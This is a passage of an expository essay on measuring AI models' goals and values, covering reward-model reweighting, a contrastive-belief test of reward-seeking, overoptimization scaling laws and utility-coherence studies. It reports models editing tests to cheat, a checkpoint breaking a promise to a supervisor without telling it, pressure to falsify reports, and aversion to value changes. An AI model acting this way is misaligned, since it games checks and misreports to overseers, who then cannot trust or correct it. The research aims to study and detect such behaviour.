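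Length explains only about 60% of the reduction in weight, since pairs with a similar difference in length but no refusal had an average weight of 0.56. Wang and colleagues then set the weights of all 2,112 pairs back to 1 and retrained. Accuracy fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1, and the gain on Hard comparisons remained. This is good evidence that the reduced weights on these pairs caused most of the fall.

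The finer target has separate observables for chat, programming, mathematics, requests the model should refuse, and harmless requests that sound alarming. Each category has its own Easy, Normal and Hard losses. With this target, accuracy on the harmless requests fell by only 1.7 points, but the gain on Hard comparisons was smaller and the loss on RewardBench 2 was larger than with the coarser target.

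The weights also worked on some models for which nobody had computed susceptibilities. With three observables, reusing the weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and by 13.6 on the 27-billion-parameter version, but by only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B. Measurements from one model can therefore guide the training of others in the same family, though they seem to be much less useful for a different family. The result within the family is more encouraging than Truong's failure to match training runs by coarse descriptors.

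### Who specified the preference

The reward-model study is probably the clearest case so far of using a macroscopic formalism to change a large model's preferences. A few posterior averages and their responses to data were enough to choose a new training set, and the retrained model gave less weight to style.

But the benchmark's makers determined what the preference was for by deciding which answers were correct and which differences were only stylistic. If Wang and colleagues had reversed the signs in the target, the same susceptibilities would have produced weights for making the model more sensitive to style. They expect targets for sycophancy to be harder to specify than those for style, because sycophancy is more entangled with real quality.

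A bias that no benchmark measures would not appear in the observables. MATS, a research training programme, describes an automated search which found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favours answers with redundant spacing. Few people would have thought to build a benchmark for that. Such a search could suggest new observables for patterning, though someone would still have to judge whether each preference it found was a mistake.

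Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Bias Substitution* that correcting a reward model for a single bias, such as length, can shift the pressure of later training onto correlated biases. The collapse on harmless requests was similar, because correcting for style taught the model to favour refusals. Wang and colleagues noticed it only because the benchmark had a category for such requests. They did not train an assistant with the corrected reward model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over.

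### Teaching a model that its grader and its users disagree

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) addresses a question much closer to the one about A and B. During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's outputs. A model that tries to do what its users or developers want and one that tries to please the grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the study changes what the model believes the grader rewards.

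Researchers make two copies of a model and fine-tune each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python), while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

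The documents describe only what the grader and the users prefer. If they had described models writing comprehensions, the copies might simply have imitated them. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because models can recognize that as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that choice.

Changing only the model's beliefs about the grader would not have been enough, since a model whose goal is to help users might infer that users share the grader's taste. Something similar happened in early experiments, when the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that European law required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse European law, and wrote comprehensions. Teaching the model that the grader and users have opposing tastes removes this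 ambiguity.

The measurement is a difference between the copies. If p₁ is the share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users don't, and p₂ is the share in the reverse case, then

gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The logarithms keep the gap meaningful when a share is near 0% or 100% and has little room to move.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In most tests the gaps correctly favoured the party each version had learned to please. But in three of four sets of tasks, the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader over users. Højmark and colleagues suggest that its training had not fully overcome the original model's leaning towards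 the grader. That is plausible, because the gaps had moved towards users. With a model of unknown loyalties, however, researchers would have had no grounds for explaining the result this way.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained with reinforcement learning. The training had led both models to cheat by editing the tests that checked their code. On short programming tasks, this training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model. The documents never mentioned the cheating, so the models seem to have learned something broader than this one way of cheating.

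The main experiments used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results may not hold for the released model. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during the run, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have widened too, so this explanation is less likely.

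Coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the test with honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The task required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but the model could finish only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
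|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded breaking a commitment as a serious failure, reasoned that graders check whether the tests pass, and broke its promise without telling the supervisor. A similar pattern appeared in a second task, which pressured the model to falsify reports.

### How one number can measure a goal

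The gap is as coarse as a loss or an LLC, but it bears directly on what the model is trying to do. It can do so because the experimenters built a situation in which the candidate goals lead to opposite behaviour. These idealized models show what the test can distinguish:

| Model | Comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops | Comprehensions in the reverse case | Difference |
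|---|---|---|---|
| follows the grader | 100% | 0% | +100 |
| follows users | 0% | 100% | −100 |
| always writes comprehensions | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| follows each half the time | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Giving the model this new information resembles moving the water in the rat's maze. A model that writes comprehensions out of habit would keep writing them, whereas one that pursues the grader's approval should change its code. The late checkpoint's large gap is therefore evidence of something more like a goal than a habit.

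A result near zero is much harder to interpret. The model may be acting out of habit, have divided loyalties, or be loyal to something the experiment left out, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. It may also have never absorbed the documents, or not recalled them during the task. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times to get reliable results, and they acknowledge that a null result on a new model might only reflect a poor setup.

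Interpreting even a large gap requires several assumptions. The model's concept of a grader must roughly match the one in the documents. The two sides' documents must be about equally persuasive, though an imbalance matters less when comparing checkpoints trained on the same documents. And the fine-tuning must change the model's beliefs without changing much else. The honesty documents may have violated this last assumption, because both sets made the early checkpoint break its promise less often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. The difference between the copies is therefore more reliable than either percentage alone.

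A follow-up post, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, argues that any behavioural measure of this tendency has to give the model counterfactual beliefs. One alternative is to insert the belief into the model's written reasoning and let it continue from there. This takes less work but would miss reasoning that the model doesn't write down. More capable models might also notice the implanted belief and hide the preferences the test was meant to reveal.

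The test also can't show why a model follows the grader. The model might pursue high scores for their own sake, or to avoid retraining so that it can pursue some other aim later. Both motives would produce the same gap, but a model with the second would have no reason to follow a grader that could no longer affect it. To separate the two, researchers could try teaching one copy of the model that the grader's scores still affect training and another that they no longer do.

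## Scaling studies: regularities that include a measure of preference

Experiments that teach a model new beliefs about its grader test one model at a time, whereas the scaling laws for loss cover whole families of models, and engineers can use them to forecast a model's loss before training it. Researchers have looked for similar regularities in quantities related to models' values, and have found one fairly precise law and some looser trends.

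### Too much optimization against a reward model

A reward model only imitates human judgement, so an assistant trained to score highly on it can start to give answers that people like less. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out how the problem grows.

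"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people, because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. The researchers called this model's score the gold reward. They used the model to label pairs of answers, then trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights on those labels. They tracked the gold reward as they optimized a language model against a proxy.

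The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n takes the chosen answers further from what the model would ordinarily write. Gao and colleagues measure this distance by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n sampling it is

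KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

They write d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold reward over the starting model. These formulas fitted their results:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. The first formula peaks at d = α/2β, and the second where ln d = α/β − 1. Suppose that α is 0.8 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n sampling (both numbers are invented). The peak is then at d = 2:

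| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.10 | 0.64 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

With these constants, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from eight, although the proxy score keeps rising.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. The formula's constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the researchers could predict the highest gold reward for proxies of different sizes. They think β mostly reflects the proxy's failures on answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, longer answers might always be better in the proxy's training data, even though answers beyond a certain length are not. If they are right, the formula is a macroscopic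 law about out-of-distribution behaviour, which loss scaling laws don't provide.

But nobody can calculate R without a gold reward. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. If the gold model had learned from people who reward flattery, the language model at the peak of the curve could be much like the approval-seeking assistant B.

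Later work has extended the law without removing this requirement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also describes methods that train on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward.

There is less evidence about the effect of the language model's size. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion weights, and the gold reward peaked at almost the same distance for both. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that with the methods that skip the reward model, a model with 6.9 billion weights over-optimized less than one with 1 billion.

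Developers can also collect new human judgements and retrain the reward model during optimization. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the optimization into k such rounds adds βd ln k to the final gold reward. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that retraining slows over-optimization but the gains shrink with each round.

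Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain how the achievable gain depends on the amount of human feedback. They treat each possible answer's gold reward as a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of m draws is typically about σ√(2 ln m) above average. A KL divergence of K gives the language model roughly the freedom to choose among e^K answers, and M comparisons contain information about at most 2M answers. The gain is therefore limited by whichever is smaller:

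gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here p is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When the amount of feedback limits the gain, and ignoring p, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 11%. In the experiments, formulas of this kind accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain. The gold reward again came from a model, with 70 billion weights.

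The gold rewards in this theory are random numbers, so the bound is the same whether they represent honesty or flattery.

### How consistently a model errs

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether more capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal at all. They give a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its average error into two parts:

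error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. The study's main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the total error.

For programming tasks, each test counts as 1 if the model's code passes it and 0 if the code fails. Suppose two models each fail an average of two tests out of ten. The first always fails the same two, so its error is all bias and its incoherence is 0. The second has a 20% chance of failing each test. Its average score on each test is 0.8, so the squared bias is 0.04, the variance is 0.16, and the incoherence is 0.16/0.20, or 0.8.

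Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and Alibaba's Qwen3 family on tasks including science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. This doesn't seem to be only because harder questions need more reasoning. When the researchers split the answers to each science question at the median length, the longer answers were more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

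The relationship with size was less consistent. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that minimizes a simple mathematical function. Larger transformers reduced bias faster than variance, as if they learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

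Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. This would be important for safety if it held generally, but their incoherence measure can't show which goal a system is pursuing. An assistant that always sided with mistaken users and one that always refused to answer them would both have an incoherence of 0.

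Bias also has no meaning without a correct answer. Suppose B has a 70% chance of agreeing with each mistaken user. If the correct behaviour is to contradict them, B's error is 0.7, the variance is 0.21 and the incoherence is 0.3. If agreeing were counted as correct instead, the same answers would have an error of 0.3 and an incoherence of 0.7. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear correct answers for this reason. On open-ended safety questions, they could measure only how much the answers varied.

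They also point out that some of a system's bias can come from a training objective that differs from what its developers intended. They think this part was negligible in their tasks, but they worry that where it isn't, it would dominate as more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds. The trend towards incoherence is therefore weak evidence about cases like B's, in which training rewards the wrong thing.

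### Preferences that grow more coherent with scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure what language models prefer. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models many pairs of these outcomes and asked each model which one it would prefer, allowing it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders to estimate the probability of each choice.

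To these probabilities they fitted a utility function that gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The predicted probability that the model chooses x over y is

P = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues judged coherence partly by how well the fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fit. These predictions became steadily more accurate with model scale. They also counted cycles, in which a model prefers x to y and y to z but z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle.

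These coherence scores don't measure what a model prefers. If another model made the opposite choice every time, its average utilities would all change sign, but its accuracy and number of cycles would be the same. Similarly, reversing every spin in a magnet with no external field reverses its magnetization but doesn't change its energy. To find out whether a model prefers less poverty or more, one has to look at the fitted utilities.

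Some trends in the fitted utilities also concern what the models prefer. As models became more capable, their utilities grew more similar to one another, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is due to overlapping training data. More capable models were more averse to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, but also more averse to having their own values changed. The researchers could measure trends like these because they had written outcomes about such subjects and rated how much power each would give an AI.

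The most widely discussed results were exchange rates between lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve a ln N + b to the utility of saving N people, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American ones.

Small changes in utility can change these exchange rates a lot. If two countries have the same a, the rate between them is e^(d/a), where d is the difference in their b values. With a = 0.2 and d = 0.46, the rate is about 10. Halving d to 0.23 reduces it to about 3.2. A change of wording could therefore alter an exchange rate substantially without changing the order in which a model ranks the countries.

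### Rewording the questions

To check whether wording mattered, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions within long programming tasks. They tested GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, and each model's utilities remained highly correlated across these changes.

Other changes had larger effects. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that option in every comparison. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers result largely from how the question is asked.

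Mazeika and colleagues have a partial answer to this worry. Models that must choose between A and B sometimes pick the same letter whichever outcome it stands for, and the researchers treat this as a way of expressing indifference. They average over both orders, which turns such answers into a 50% preference for each outcome and made the utilities fit better. But averaging would not remove a slight leaning that decides the answer only when the model has no neutral option. Such a leaning may be real, but it is poor evidence that GPT-4o would sacrifice ten Americans to save one Japanese person.

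The original question was also ambiguous. It asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and a model could read this as a choice between two pieces of good news rather than a decision about whom to save. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter reran the experiment on GPT-4o with wording that made clear the people in the other option would die. The number of American lives equal to one Japanese life fell from 6.2 to 1.7. Mazeika replied that the new wording describes different states of the world, so some change is to be expected. But he agreed that the models don't have a single utility function, and said that letting them reason first brings the exchange rates much closer to 1.

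Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, dispute the trend in coherence itself. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They kept 100 of these sets and compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. On average, models met this standard across all seven versions in only 59.5% of cases, and larger models were not reliably better:

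| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The models knew which versions were better. When they compared two versions directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average.

This test is strict, since one small dip among seven choice rates counts as a failure. The rates did mostly rise with desirability. Ajayi and colleagues also note that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Still, whether coherence grows with scale seems to depend on how researchers measure it. Reasoning improved coherence at all three sizes.

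Even when a model's answers are very coherent, they may not match its behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven recent models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, but reports a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) instead inferred preferences from models' choices among actions with uncertain outcomes. These inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did.

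### Forecasting a measurement or forecasting conduct

These studies show that coarse regularities can concern values as well as loss. But in each case people supplied the content by choosing the gold reward, the correct answers or the list of outcomes. The regularities can help forecast what the same instrument would measure in another model trained in a similar way.

A correlation across models can't show that the questionnaire measures what determines a model's behavior in situations the questionnaire doesn't cover. It also describes a population of models, and any one model may be an exception. Mazeika and colleagues found that some highly capable models did not share the general aversion to coercive power, so anyone who judged one of those models by the trend would have been wrong even about its answers to the questionnaire.
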